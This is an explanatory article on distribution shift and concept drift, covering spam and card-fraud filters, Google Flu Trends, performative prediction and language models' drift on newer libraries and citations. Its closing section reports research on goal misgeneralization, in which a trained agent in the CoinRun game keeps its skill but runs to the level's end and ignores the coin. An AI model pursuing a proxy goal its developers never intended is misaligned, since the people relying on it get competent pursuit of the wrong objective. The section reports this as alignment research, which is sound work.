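# Distribution shift and concept drift in rule-based and learned AI systems

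## Systems built at one time and used at another

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to build an AI system and the data it receives in use. Concept drift is the case in which the right answer for the same input changes over time. A system that did well in its developers' tests can do badly when people use it later, sometimes years later, even if its code has not changed.

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) begins with an email spam filter that took a few years to develop. If the types of spam have changed in the meantime, its developers have to ask whether the filter is still usable or needs adapting. In the first chapter, Amos Storkey gives another example involving elapsed time, in which a consultancy sells network-intrusion detection software trained on data that are now four years old. He also describes mismatches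 with other sources. A camera company wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras, and a government wants to copy a measure against underage drinking because it worked in another country.

### Inputs, correct outputs and expected error

In the spam filter example, the input, X, is whatever the filter can use about a message, such as its words, sender and links. The correct output, Y, is "spam" or "legitimate", as a careful recipient would judge it. When someone has supplied the correct output for a message, that output is called the message's label. The filter is a decision function, f, which takes an input x and returns an answer f(x).

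A joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives the probability of every pairing of an input with a correct output. In an invented example, a very crude email filter checks only whether a message contains a link to an unfamiliar site and flags every message that does. The joint distribution for this inbox then has four entries, given here as counts per 1,000 messages.

| Message | When the filter was new | A year later | Filter's answer |
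|---|---|---|---|
| Link, spam | 300 | 100 | right |
| Link, legitimate | 50 | 50 | wrong |
| No link, spam | 100 | 300 | wrong |
| No link, legitimate | 550 | 550 | right |

The expected error of a filter is its average error over the whole joint distribution. To get it, one scores each pairing 0 if the filter answers correctly and 1 if it does not, multiplies by the probability of the pairing, and adds up:

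R(f) = Σ P(x,y) · L(y, f(x)), where L is the 0-or-1 score.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the same quantity as an integral. With this scoring, it is the probability of a misclassification. For the new filter, that probability is (50 + 100) / 1,000, or 15 percent. A year later, after the spammers have largely stopped sending links, it is 35 percent.

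The filter is the same in both columns, but expected error depends on both the function and the distribution, and the developers control only the function. The higher error rate does not mean they should have replaced the filter, because no rule based only on links would do better in the second year. Flagging nothing would be wrong for 400 messages in 1,000, and flagging everything would be wrong for 600. Here the error rate rose because links became a weaker clue. In other cases a better function exists, and the rise in the error rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations.

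Writing the joint distribution as P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) helps to locate a change. P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each correct output is for a given input. In the invented inbox, both factors changed. Messages with links fell from 350 to 150 in 1,000, and the chance that such a message is spam fell from 86 to 67 percent. A change in P(X) only is called covariate shift, and a change in P(Y|X) is called concept drift. Label shift is a change in how common each correct output is, while the inputs typical of each output stay the same.

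### What a test score promises

Nobody can compute the expected error of a real filter, because nobody knows the true joint distribution. Developers instead fit or tune the filter on some of their examples, hold back the rest, and report the share of held-back messages that the filter gets wrong. To treat that share as a forecast, they must assume that every example, whether in the training data, the test data or the mail that arrives after release, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say that textbook machine learning takes this for granted. Storkey says that textbook methods presume either that the conditions of training and use match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

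If the assumption holds, a test set can give a precise estimate of the filter's error rate. If the true expected error is 15 percent and the test set holds 1,000 messages, the standard deviation of the measured rate is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. About 95 percent of such test sets will therefore give a figure within about two points of the true rate. With 100,000 messages, the margin is about a fifth of a point. This is true however the filter works, as long as the developers did not use the test messages to build it.

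A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the 15 percent figure for the year in which the developers collected the mail. Adding more mail from that year does not bring the estimate closer to the following year's 35 percent.

Developers often shuffle their archive before dividing it into training and test sets. Both sets then contain messages from the same months, which makes the effect of later changes easy to miss. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, has the same limit. In his closing comments in the 2009 volume, Masashi Sugiyama warns that cross-validation's error estimates are heavily biased when the inputs shift and the model is too simple to express the true relation between input and output. Testing on the most recent months instead of a random sample gives some indication of how the system handles change, but only change that has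 already happened.

The assumption that examples are independent can also fail. Five hundred near-identical messages from one spam campaign carry little more information than a single message, so treating them as independent makes the test score's margin of error too narrow. Distribution shift doesn't affect the score's precision, but the score then measures performance on the old distribution rather than the one the system now faces.

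Which of two spam filters works better can depend on the mail they later receive. In a book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amir Globerson and coworkers describe training classifiers on 4,000 emails from one inbox and testing them on 7,500 emails from three others. A linear support vector machine, a standard method that weights the words in a message and draws a straight boundary between the two classes, classified 77.2 percent of the test emails correctly. Their own variant, trained to withstand the loss of the 14 most informative words in each message, reached 86.6 percent. They caution that the variant can do worse than the standard method when no words go missing. Developers who compared the two on a test set resembling the training mail could therefore choose the wrong one for later mail.

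### Two ways to get a decision function

AI systems fall into two families according to where the decision function comes from.

People write the rules in a rule-based system. A mail administrator might decide that a message is spam if it contains a link to an unfamiliar site and the sender is not in the recipient's address book. Expert systems apply the same approach on a larger scale. Specialists state what they know as facts and if-then rules, often hundreds of them, and a program called an inference engine works out which rules apply to each case. People who write rules do not need labelled examples, although they have usually seen many cases in their work.

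To build a learned model, developers choose a family of candidate functions and supply labelled examples, and an algorithm searches the family for a function that makes few errors on those examples. As Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the problem, the goal is a low expected error, meaning the average error over the distribution. The algorithm has only the training data, so it uses the average error on the examples as an estimate, which is only as good as the match between the examples and the distribution.

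Rule-based and learned systems differ in how they are made, though the finished systems can look much the same. Ross Quinlan's 1980s program ID3 built a tree of questions about an object's attributes that ends in a classification. The tree is a learned model because ID3 fitted it to examples, even though it could easily be mistaken for an expert's work. In some hybrid systems, people write the rules and an algorithm fits the weights that decide how much each rule counts.

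The formula for expected error depends on f but not on how f was produced. In the invented inbox, the filter's error would have risen from 15 to 35 percent whether an administrator or an algorithm had written the rule.

Rule-based and learned systems both normally stay fixed after release. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) observe in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that most machine learning systems work in batch mode, analysing a body of historical data once to produce a model of the world as it was at that moment. Rules stay as written until somebody edits them. To update either kind of system, developers usually prepare and check a new version away from users, then release it in place of the old one. They have good reason to work this way, because a test result applies to the version tested, and a system that altered itself every day would soon be one that nobody had tested. The correct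 outputs needed for an update may also arrive late or cost money to obtain.

Webb and colleagues use tax law as an example. When the law changes, so do the characteristics that mark a taxpayer as compliant. A program whose rules encode the old law will keep applying it until someone rewrites the rules, and a model fitted to old returns will in effect do the same until someone refits it. Most programs do not revise themselves as new examples come in, though some do, including the early systems STAGGER and FLORA.

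### Where the words come from

The term "concept" came to machine learning from psychology. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, early work on classifiers grew out of artificial intelligence research on learning concepts such as "circle" or "triangle", where a learner had mastered a concept if it could sort instances into those that belong and those that do not. If the concept changes, the correct sorting changes too. *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) has "concept drift" in its subtitle and introduces the idea with an example from weather prediction. A low barometer sometimes means rain and sometimes does not, which is noise. For months after a volcanic eruption, however, signs that used to predict rain well may predict it poorly, while formerly useless signs become informative. A learner has to distinguish this change, which is drift, from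 noise.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the statistical term "covariate shift" (a covariate is an input variable) for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper deals with situations such as sample surveys, where the inputs in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Shimodaira later recalled that a senior colleague, Shun-ichi Amari, asked at a workshop why it was called that, which he took as proof that the name was not self-explanatory. Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace the later term "dataset shift" to the 2009 volume, which grew out of a 2006 workshop at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. They list half a dozen competing names for the same idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". Usage of "concept drift" also still varies. Webb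 and colleagues define a concept as the entire joint distribution, so they count any change in it over time as concept drift, whereas narrower usage keeps the term for changes in P(Y|X).

### Three questions

Storkey's consultancy, whose training data is four years old, needs to find out which changes in network traffic or in the attackers' methods lead to which wrong answers, and whether hand-written rules would have failed in the same way.

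Philosophers asked a form of the question of whether a better choice of method would avoid dataset shift long before software existed. In a chapter for the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, David Corfield connects dataset shift with the problem of induction, particularly how much background knowledge people need before past experience justifies confident predictions about the future or another place. Storkey similarly comments that training data are of no use in a new setting without knowledge of which shifts are possible.

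The consultancy can monitor the system by comparing recent data or errors with those of a reference period. It can recalibrate the model, adjusting its predicted probabilities to match the frequencies now observed, or retrain it on newer data. Storkey describes the choice as between a whole further analysis and a few simple changes. Which of the two is enough depends on what has changed and how much the consultancy can learn about the change from its data.

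## The kinds of change and how to tell them apart

The kinds of change are easiest to compare using one example, an invented card-fraud filter. Its only input is whether a payment is foreign or domestic, and it flags every foreign payment. At the start, 10 percent of payments are foreign, and 60 percent of foreign payments and 2 percent of domestic ones are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 payments, the filter flags 400 legitimate foreign ones and misses 180 domestic frauds, so its error is 5.8 percent.

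If a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged customer count as equally bad, the best rule with this input is to flag a type of payment when more than half the payments of that type are fraudulent. The table compares the starting situation with the results of three separate changes.

| Per 10,000 payments | Start | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, fraud | 600 | 2,400 | 100 | 77 |
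| Foreign, legitimate | 400 | 1,600 | 900 | 430 |
| Domestic, fraud | 180 | 120 | 720 | 23 |
| Domestic, legitimate | 8,820 | 5,880 | 8,280 | 9,470 |
| Error if the bank flags foreign payments | 5.8% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| Error if the bank flags nothing | 7.8% | 25.2% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

### Covariate shift

Foreign payments rise from 10 to 40 percent of the total, say because the holiday season has begun. A foreign payment is still fraudulent 60 percent of the time and a domestic one 2 percent of the time. This is covariate shift:

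P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X), while P_old(Y|X) = P_new(Y|X).

The error rate roughly triples, to 17.2 percent, because the bank now has a larger share of foreign payments, which are harder to judge. The filter is as accurate as before on each type of payment, misjudging 40 percent of foreign payments and 2 percent of domestic ones. Flagging foreign payments is still the best rule.

The card filter's error triples even though its decision boundary stays where it was. IEEE's overview *Concept drift*, by contrast, describes a change in P(Y|X) as the case that actually harms predictive performance, because only then does the boundary have to move. More payments of the same kind would not bring the bank's 17.2 percent down either. The bank would need another input, such as whether the customer had recently bought a plane ticket. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement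 Learning and AI* (2025) treats covariate shift as a shortage of training data that more data can fix, where available. That is plausible for the paper's own case, a traffic-signal controller that meets unfamiliar traffic volumes.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) splits covariate shift, which it calls virtual drift, into two forms. In zoom-in drift, inputs concentrate in a region that the earlier data covered only thinly. The correct answers there have not changed, but the model learned only a rough boundary because it had few examples. In expansionary drift, inputs come from a region that the earlier data did not cover at all. An approximate example, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

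The card filter is too simple to show the difference, since it has only two possible inputs. A filter that also used the country might have learned about Portugal from only 20 payments. A surge of travel to Portugal would then be zoom-in drift, and the first payments from a country that no customer had visited before would be expansionary drift. For that new country, nobody can check whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same, because there are no earlier data to compare with. Cossu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether inputs from the part of the input space already observed keep their classification.

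### Concept drift

Now the share of foreign payments stays at 10 percent, but thieves change their habits. Fraud becomes 10 percent of foreign payments and 8 percent of domestic ones. This is concept drift:

P_old(Y|X) ≠ P_new(Y|X).

The filter's error is 16.2 percent, while flagging nothing would give 8.2 percent, so the bank would do better to switch the filter off. Under covariate shift the error is only one percentage point higher, at 17.2 percent, but the bank should keep the filter. To tell the two cases apart, the bank has to look at the fraud rate within each type of payment.

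Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that a change in P(X) can be detected without labels, but detecting a change in P(Y|X) typically requires them. A monitor that tracked only the share of foreign transactions would therefore raise an alarm under covariate shift and miss the concept drift. Fraud labels also arrive late because they depend on chargebacks, the reversals of disputed payments (Awad and Sengar, 2026, *When Does Oversampling Help?*).

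*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of concept drift that involves no adversary. For someone reading property news to find a flat, articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. After the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the reverse is true, even if the news portal still publishes the same mix of articles.

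Webb and colleagues use the term subconcept drift for concept drift confined to part of the input space, as when a new form of fraud appears while older forms continue unchanged. In the card example, fraud rates change for both types of payment, so they would call this full-concept drift. The distinction affects how much of a model its developers have to replace.

### Label shift and the overlap between categories

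In the last variant, the police break up several gangs. Overall fraud falls from 7.8 to 1 percent of payments, but the remaining thieves behave as thieves did before, and so do honest customers. About 77 percent of frauds are still foreign, as are 4.3 percent of legitimate payments. This is label shift:

P_old(Y) ≠ P_new(Y), while P_old(X|Y) = P_new(X|Y).

Bayes' rule gives the effect on the filter. For any type of payment x, the odds of fraud are a product of two ratios:

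P(fraud|x) / P(legitimate|x) = [P(x|fraud) / P(x|legitimate)] × [P(fraud) / P(legitimate)].

For foreign payments, the first ratio is about 17.7, and label shift does not change it. The second falls from 0.085 to 0.010. The odds that a foreign payment is fraudulent therefore fall from 1.5 to about 0.18, and the probability falls from 60 to 15 percent. For domestic payments, the probability falls from 2 to 0.24 percent. The label shift has changed P(Y|X), so it also meets the definition of concept drift. It has changed P(X) too, by reducing the foreign share of payments to 5.1 percent.

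Flagging foreign payments stops being the best rule once the overall fraud rate drops below about 5.3 percent. At 1 percent, the filter makes more than four times as many mistakes as having no filter. Yet its error rate has fallen from 5.8 to 4.5 percent, so a bank that tracked only this figure would think the filter had improved.

Awad and Sengar write that a change in P(X) or P(Y) alone does not require the model to adapt. If "alone" means that P(X|Y) stays fixed, the card filter is a counterexample. If it means that P(Y|X) stays fixed, Webb and colleagues' account of how these quantities are linked implies that P(Y) can change only because P(X) does. Under covariate shift, for instance, overall fraud rises from 7.8 to 25.2 percent just because there are more foreign payments. The transportation paper nonetheless defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, which is covariate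 shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues are inconsistent, fixing P(X|Y) in their formal definition but P(Y|X) in their closing summary.

Cerqueira and colleagues accept that the categories can overlap. The names are still useful because each identifies what has stayed the same. If the bank knows that P(X|Y) is unchanged, it can work out the fraud rate for every type of payment from just a new estimate of the overall fraud rate, which makes repair much easier.

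Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a causal condition: covariate shift occurs only where the inputs cause the correct output, and label shift only where the correct output causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They class card fraud as a problem where the inputs are the cause, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. On that view, the police raids could not produce label shift. The same figures would count as a joint change in P(X) and P(Y|X), which they considered impossible to solve at the time. Webb and colleagues doubt that the causal condition is useful, since in many tasks some inputs influence the class, others result from it and others share a cause with it. Card fraud looks like such a mixture, because a thief's plans affect where the payment comes from, though the filter's arithmetic is the same whatever the direction of causation.

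### Patterns in time

The table shows only the state before and after each change. Abrupt drift goes from one to the other at once, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor that slowly wears out, and Webb and colleagues describe card fraud changing as customers receive cards with RFID chips, until everybody has one. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more frequent. Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern, such as winter spending.

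For gradual drift, Webb and colleagues give a formula under the name probabilistic drift:

P_t(X,Y) = (1 − f_t) · P_old(X,Y) + f_t · P_new(X,Y).

Here f_t is the share of cases that follow the new pattern, and it rises from 0 to 1. If the card filter moves from the start to the concept-drift column in this way, the fraud rate among foreign payments is 60 − 50f_t percent. When f_t reaches 0.2, this rate is 50 percent and the filter is no better than flagging nothing, although its error has risen only from 5.8 to 7.9 percent and most of the rise is still to come.

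Gradual and incremental drift can be hard to tell apart. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) note in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that some researchers count incremental drift as a type of gradual drift. If each payment independently follows either the old or the new pattern, the mixture is itself an intermediate distribution, so payment data cannot show whether the drift is gradual or incremental. The two can be distinguished when the old pattern returns in runs, as when a reader goes back to an earlier interest for a few weeks.

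Webb and colleagues also distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between its first and last distributions, from its path length, which is the total distance covered in between. In a perfectly regular yearly cycle, the magnitude from one December to the next is zero, but the path length may be large. A bank that compared only data from each December would find no change, even if the filter had performed badly every summer. A regular cycle is at least predictable, unlike a stock-market crash.

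### Rival names

Researchers do not agree on names for these kinds of change. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses "distributional shift" as a synonym for real drift, a change in P(Y|X), and contrasts it with covariate shift. The transportation paper uses the same phrase for covariate, label and concept shift together, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) likewise uses "distribution shift" as the general term. A claim that a method handles distributional shift may therefore refer to one kind of change or to all of them.

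Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change over time in P(X,Y). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) discusses the narrower sense but adopts this broad one because a growing number of publications use it. The meaning of "virtual drift" has changed more than once. According to Gama and colleagues, it first referred to an apparent change caused by incomplete data rather than by a change in the world. Some later authors used it for changes in the data that move the decision boundary, and others used it for changes that don't affect the target concept.

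"Prior probability shift" is usually another name for label shift, as in *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026), a statistics paper that reserves "label shift" for categorical outcomes. However, Webb and colleagues list it as a name for a change in P(Y|X). Papers can also misclassify examples. Khan and Sadaoui class customers' holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. Under their own formulas, the reverse would be closer to correct, because holiday spending mainly affects which payments arrive, while new tactics affect which of them are fraudulent.

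From here on, "distribution shift" means any difference in P(X,Y) between training and use. "Covariate shift" (virtual drift), "label shift" and "concept drift" (real drift) have the meanings defined in the formulas above. When label shift also changes P(Y|X), "label shift" is a better name than "concept drift" because it is more specific.

### Noise, faulty records and disguises

Even when nothing changes, 40 percent of the filter's flags are wrong on average. This is noise, and the number of wrong flags varies from day to day. Among 100 foreign payments at the start, the expected number of frauds is 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. A day with 52 frauds is within normal variation, but a day with 15 is strong evidence that something has changed.

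An outlier is a single odd case, such as one very large payment from a customer who never spends much. Gama and colleagues say that outliers require no adaptation, and IEEE warns that a learner becomes unstable if it treats noise as drift. Short episodes are harder to classify. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, a day of online discounts when an American shop's sales look unlike those of almost any other day. The day's sales all follow one pattern, so they are not outliers, but a system that adapts to them and fails to change back may do worse the next day. Researchers disagree about whether such a "blip" counts as drift. Khan and Sadaoui require a new pattern to remain stable for some time, which reduces false alarms but delays the response.

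Sometimes the records change while the world stays the same. Suppose a software update leaves the country field empty on a tenth of the bank's domestic payments, and the bank records them as foreign. The foreign share appears to rise from 10 to 19 percent, and the fraud rate among "foreign" payments appears to fall from 60 to 33 percent. The filter's error rises from 5.8 to 14.4 percent. Formally, this is a distribution shift, because the relation between the recorded inputs and the correct outputs has changed. If the bank mistook it for a change in thieves' behaviour and fitted a new rule, the best rule would flag nothing and have an error of 7.8 percent. Repairing the field would return the error to 5.8 percent.

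Papers do not always distinguish such faults from drift. Gama and colleagues, for example, illustrate abrupt drift with the replacement sensor in the chemical plant, which is a change in measurement. A bank can tell the two apart by running the same raw payments through the old and new software. If the recorded inputs differ, the fault is in the software.

Deliberate disguise can also cause shift. A thief abroad might route a payment through a domestic shop so that the filter misses it. The payment is still fraudulent, and a single case hardly affects the distribution. But if half of all foreign frauds took this route, fraud would fall to 43 percent of foreign payments and rise to about 5 percent of domestic ones. The filter's error would be 8.8 percent, one percentage point higher than if it flagged nothing. This is not label shift, because overall fraud would still be 7.8 percent, and the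 change in P(Y|X) rules out covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat adversaries as a cause that can produce any kind of shift.

### Shifts that the system's own decisions cause

Thieves who disguise their payments are responding to the filter. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts such adversarial attacks as performative prediction, in which releasing a model changes the distribution it then faces. The response need not be hostile. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient may develop a condition in order to prevent it.

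Outside changes continue at the same time. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources in one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t.

The model in use is θ, D(θ) is the distribution that results from people's responses to it, and P_t is a distribution that changes for reasons unrelated to the model. The weight α_t ranges from 0, where all the data depend on the model, to 1, where none do.

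The card filter shows what can happen at α = 0. Suppose the thieves spread their frauds as in the concept-drift column whenever the bank flags foreign payments, and return to the starting pattern whenever it flags nothing. The bank releases the filter, collects new data and finds that flagging nothing would now be better. It switches the filter off, the thieves return to foreign payments, and the filter would again do better on the next batch of data. If the bank keeps retraining on the latest data, it will keep switching the filter on and off for ever.

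Lee and Zrnic call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the distribution it brings about, and neither of the bank's rules meets that definition. They call the model with the lowest error after people have responded to it performatively optimal. Of the bank's two rules, flagging nothing is the optimal one, with an error of 7.8 percent against 16.2 percent for the filter. The filter looked attractive because its error was 5.8 percent on data the bank had collected before the thieves responded.

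If part of the data keeps to the starting pattern whatever the bank does, the cycle can stop. Under the filter, fraud would then make up 10 + 50α percent of foreign payments, which is more than half once α exceeds 0.8. Flagging foreign payments would be stable from that point on. Lee and Zrnic prove a related result for models that developers can adjust smoothly. Repeated retraining keeps close to the stable model if

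ε < μ / ((1 − α_min) · β),

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, μ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, β is how much the slope of the loss depends on the data, and α_min is the smallest outside share. A larger outside share makes the condition easier to meet. The price is that the stable model itself moves when P_t does, and the more it moves in total, the weaker their guarantee becomes.

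The bank's decisions also affect which labels it gets. If it blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. They call this sample selection bias and, as with adversaries, treat it as a cause of shift. Selection can lead to covariate shift if it depends only on the input, to label shift if it depends only on the correct output, and to any kind of shift if it depends on both. Purely random selection doesn't cause these shifts. A bank that blocks every foreign payment no longer receives any foreign labels, so it cannot tell from its own records whether 60 percent of those payments are still fraudulent.

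## How learned models fail when the data change

The invented card filter has one input and two possible answers, so its failures are easy to trace. Most learned models have many more inputs, and their developers never have examples of every combination.

### Inputs that the training data barely covered

The earlier card filter that also uses the country has only 20 Portuguese payments among its 10,000 training examples. If 40 percent of all Portuguese payments are fraudulent, the best rule is to let them through. But there is a 13 percent chance that more than half of a sample of 20 will be fraudulent, in which case the filter will learn to flag all Portuguese payments. At first this mistake causes only about four extra wrong decisions in every 10,000 payments. If a cheap airline route raises Portugal's share of payments to 10 percent, it causes 200. The bank can't detect the mistake from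 its test score, because the test set also contains hardly any Portuguese payments.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, produced a similar effect with weather records. They trained the same neural network on a full year of data and then on only three months. With three months, the network had no examples from the rest of the year, and its error rose and fell much more regularly over the year, with higher peaks.

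Even the enormous collections of text and code used to train large language models cover some material sparsely. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Accuracy was almost constant across versions for functions that had never changed, but fell towards the latest versions for functions that developers had added, removed or altered. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 to 10 points on these. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 declined in parallel, though the larger ones were more accurate throughout.

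Cipollone and colleagues found that how close a library's release was to the end of a model's training data did not explain the decline. A more likely reason is that programmers have had less time to write and publish code for a new release. Stating the library version in the prompt made no measurable difference, but supplying the relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning, so a coding assistant that looks things up could do better.

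### A simple model fitted where the data used to lie

A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. In an invented example, the distance is d = v²/15, in metres, where v is the speed in metres per second. An engineer who doesn't know this runs tests at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and fits a straight line. The line with the smallest mean squared error is

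d = v − 2.5.

The line's typical error (root mean square) is 1.1 metres, which may well be good enough in town. The engineer then uses the line for motorway traffic, at 15 to 30 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 60 metres to stop, but the line predicts only 27.5. The typical error over the new range is 17.4 metres, and every prediction is too short.

This is only covariate shift, since the physics has not changed. Under covariate shift, flagging foreign payments remained the best rule for the card filter, because a filter with a single two-valued input can represent every possible rule. A straight line, however, cannot represent a curve, so the best line depends on where the data lie. For motorway speeds, the best line is d = 3v − 32.5, and its typical error is again 1.1 metres. Developers may therefore have to refit a model after a covariate shift if they chose too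 simple a family of functions.

A more flexible model can also fail. A random forest, which averages the outcomes of similar training examples, would follow the curve closely up to 15 metres per second. But it could never predict a distance longer than the longest in its training data, about 15 metres, so at 30 metres per second it would do even worse than the line. A quadratic formula would predict the distance at that speed almost perfectly, but the engineer would need to know some physics to choose it with any confidence, because the low-speed tests alone cannot show what happens at higher speeds.

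### Features that only accompanied the right answer

Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure, but typically about two weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article by David Lazer and three coauthors, explains where the service went wrong. To build the first version, Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points.

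With so many candidate search terms, some were bound to match for reasons unrelated to illness. Searches about high school basketball, for example, peak in winter, as flu does. The engineers removed those by hand, but other seasonal terms seem to have stayed in. Lazer and his coauthors describe the first version as partly detecting flu and partly detecting winter. It completely missed the H1N1 swine flu, which spread outside the usual season in 2009.

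As long as flu came only in winter, a search term related to winter predicted it about as well as one related to fever. Testing on more ordinary winters would not have shown the engineers which term tracked flu and which tracked the season. They needed data from a summer outbreak or a winter without flu.

Vela and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in a model of hospital waiting times. They refitted it on successive three-month periods and compared how much each input contributed. Depending on the period, the average age of the waiting patients raised the predicted wait, lowered it or had no effect, and the same was true of the patient's gender. Gender itself is unlikely to affect waiting times so inconsistently. It was probably correlated with something else, such as the kind of examination patients were waiting for.

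### A changed relation between input and output

Google's engineers updated Flu Trends in 2009, and the new version failed for a different reason, concept drift. The same volume of searches now corresponded to less flu. From August 2011 to September 2013, Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Its estimates for the 2011–2012 season were more than 50 percent too high, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's.

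One explanation is that people changed how they searched. News coverage of a severe flu season in 2012–2013 may have led healthy people to look up symptoms. Lazer and his coauthors accept this as a possible factor but doubt it was the main one. The overestimates had begun more than a year before that season, and the model had performed adequately during earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

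"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that Google Flu Trends overestimated flu probably because Google had changed its search engine. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone who typed "flu" might now click on a suggested search for flu treatments. If Flu Trends counted treatment searches, its estimate would rise even if no more people were ill. Google's official search blog listed 86 changes to the search engine in June and July 2012 alone.

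The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The first of the two changes came two months before the long run of overestimates. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not check whether it used these searches. If the explanation is right, the failure was easier to prevent than one caused by public alarm, because Google knew when it changed its search engine.

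Models that predict disk and job failures in data centres make more errors over time because user workloads shift and operators upgrade hardware and software, according to *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024).

A simple comparison would have revealed the problem with Google Flu Trends early. A forecast based on the CDC's own earlier figures and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) add that the problems of Flu Trends are not inherent in big-data projects generally.

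### Confidence that stays high while accuracy falls

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. The average of these probabilities over all cases is a forecast of the classifier's accuracy. At the start, the card filter gives its answer a probability of 60 percent when it flags a foreign payment and 98 percent when it passes a domestic one. Since 10 percent of payments are foreign, the average is 94.2 percent, which matches the filter's actual accuracy.

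When foreign payments rise to 40 percent of the total, average confidence and accuracy both fall to 82.8 percent, so the bank can detect the drop in accuracy from the filter's confidence scores, without any labels. Under concept drift, accuracy falls to 83.8 percent, but average confidence stays at 94.2 percent, because the mix of payments is the same and the filter still uses the old fraud rates.

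Unfamiliar inputs can even raise a model's confidence. Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)).

Let x be the size of a payment in hundreds of euros, and suppose fitting gives a = −4 and b = 1. The estimated chance of fraud is 50 percent at €400, 88 percent at €600, and above 99.9999 percent at €2,000. If the largest payment in the training data was €600, the near-certainty at €2,000 comes from the shape of the formula, because the bank has no evidence about payments of that size, most of which might be rent.

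Language models can be confidently wrong about recent material too. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models check whether citations are genuine. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of real papers flagged as suspect, rose by 35 to 62 percentage points for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick on papers from 2024 and 2025, which the researchers assumed to be later than most of the models' training data. An answer of "I don't know" would have told the user to look the paper up. Qwen3-235B also did poorly, even though its June 2025 training cutoff was the latest of the nine models from companies other than Anthropic. The researchers think that how developers train a model to abstain matters more than how recent its training data are.

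The failure can be even harder to notice in code. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model that does not detect a change in a library falls back on familiar functions, which often still run. When they do, the program passes automatic checks. A coding agent consults the documentation only when it detects that it is missing information, so it does not look up the change.

### Skill that survives the shift but serves the wrong goal

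In the cases so far, the model gets worse at its task. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a program (the agent) to earn more reward in some environment. Such an agent can keep all its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies competently but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going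 right was apparently easier to learn.

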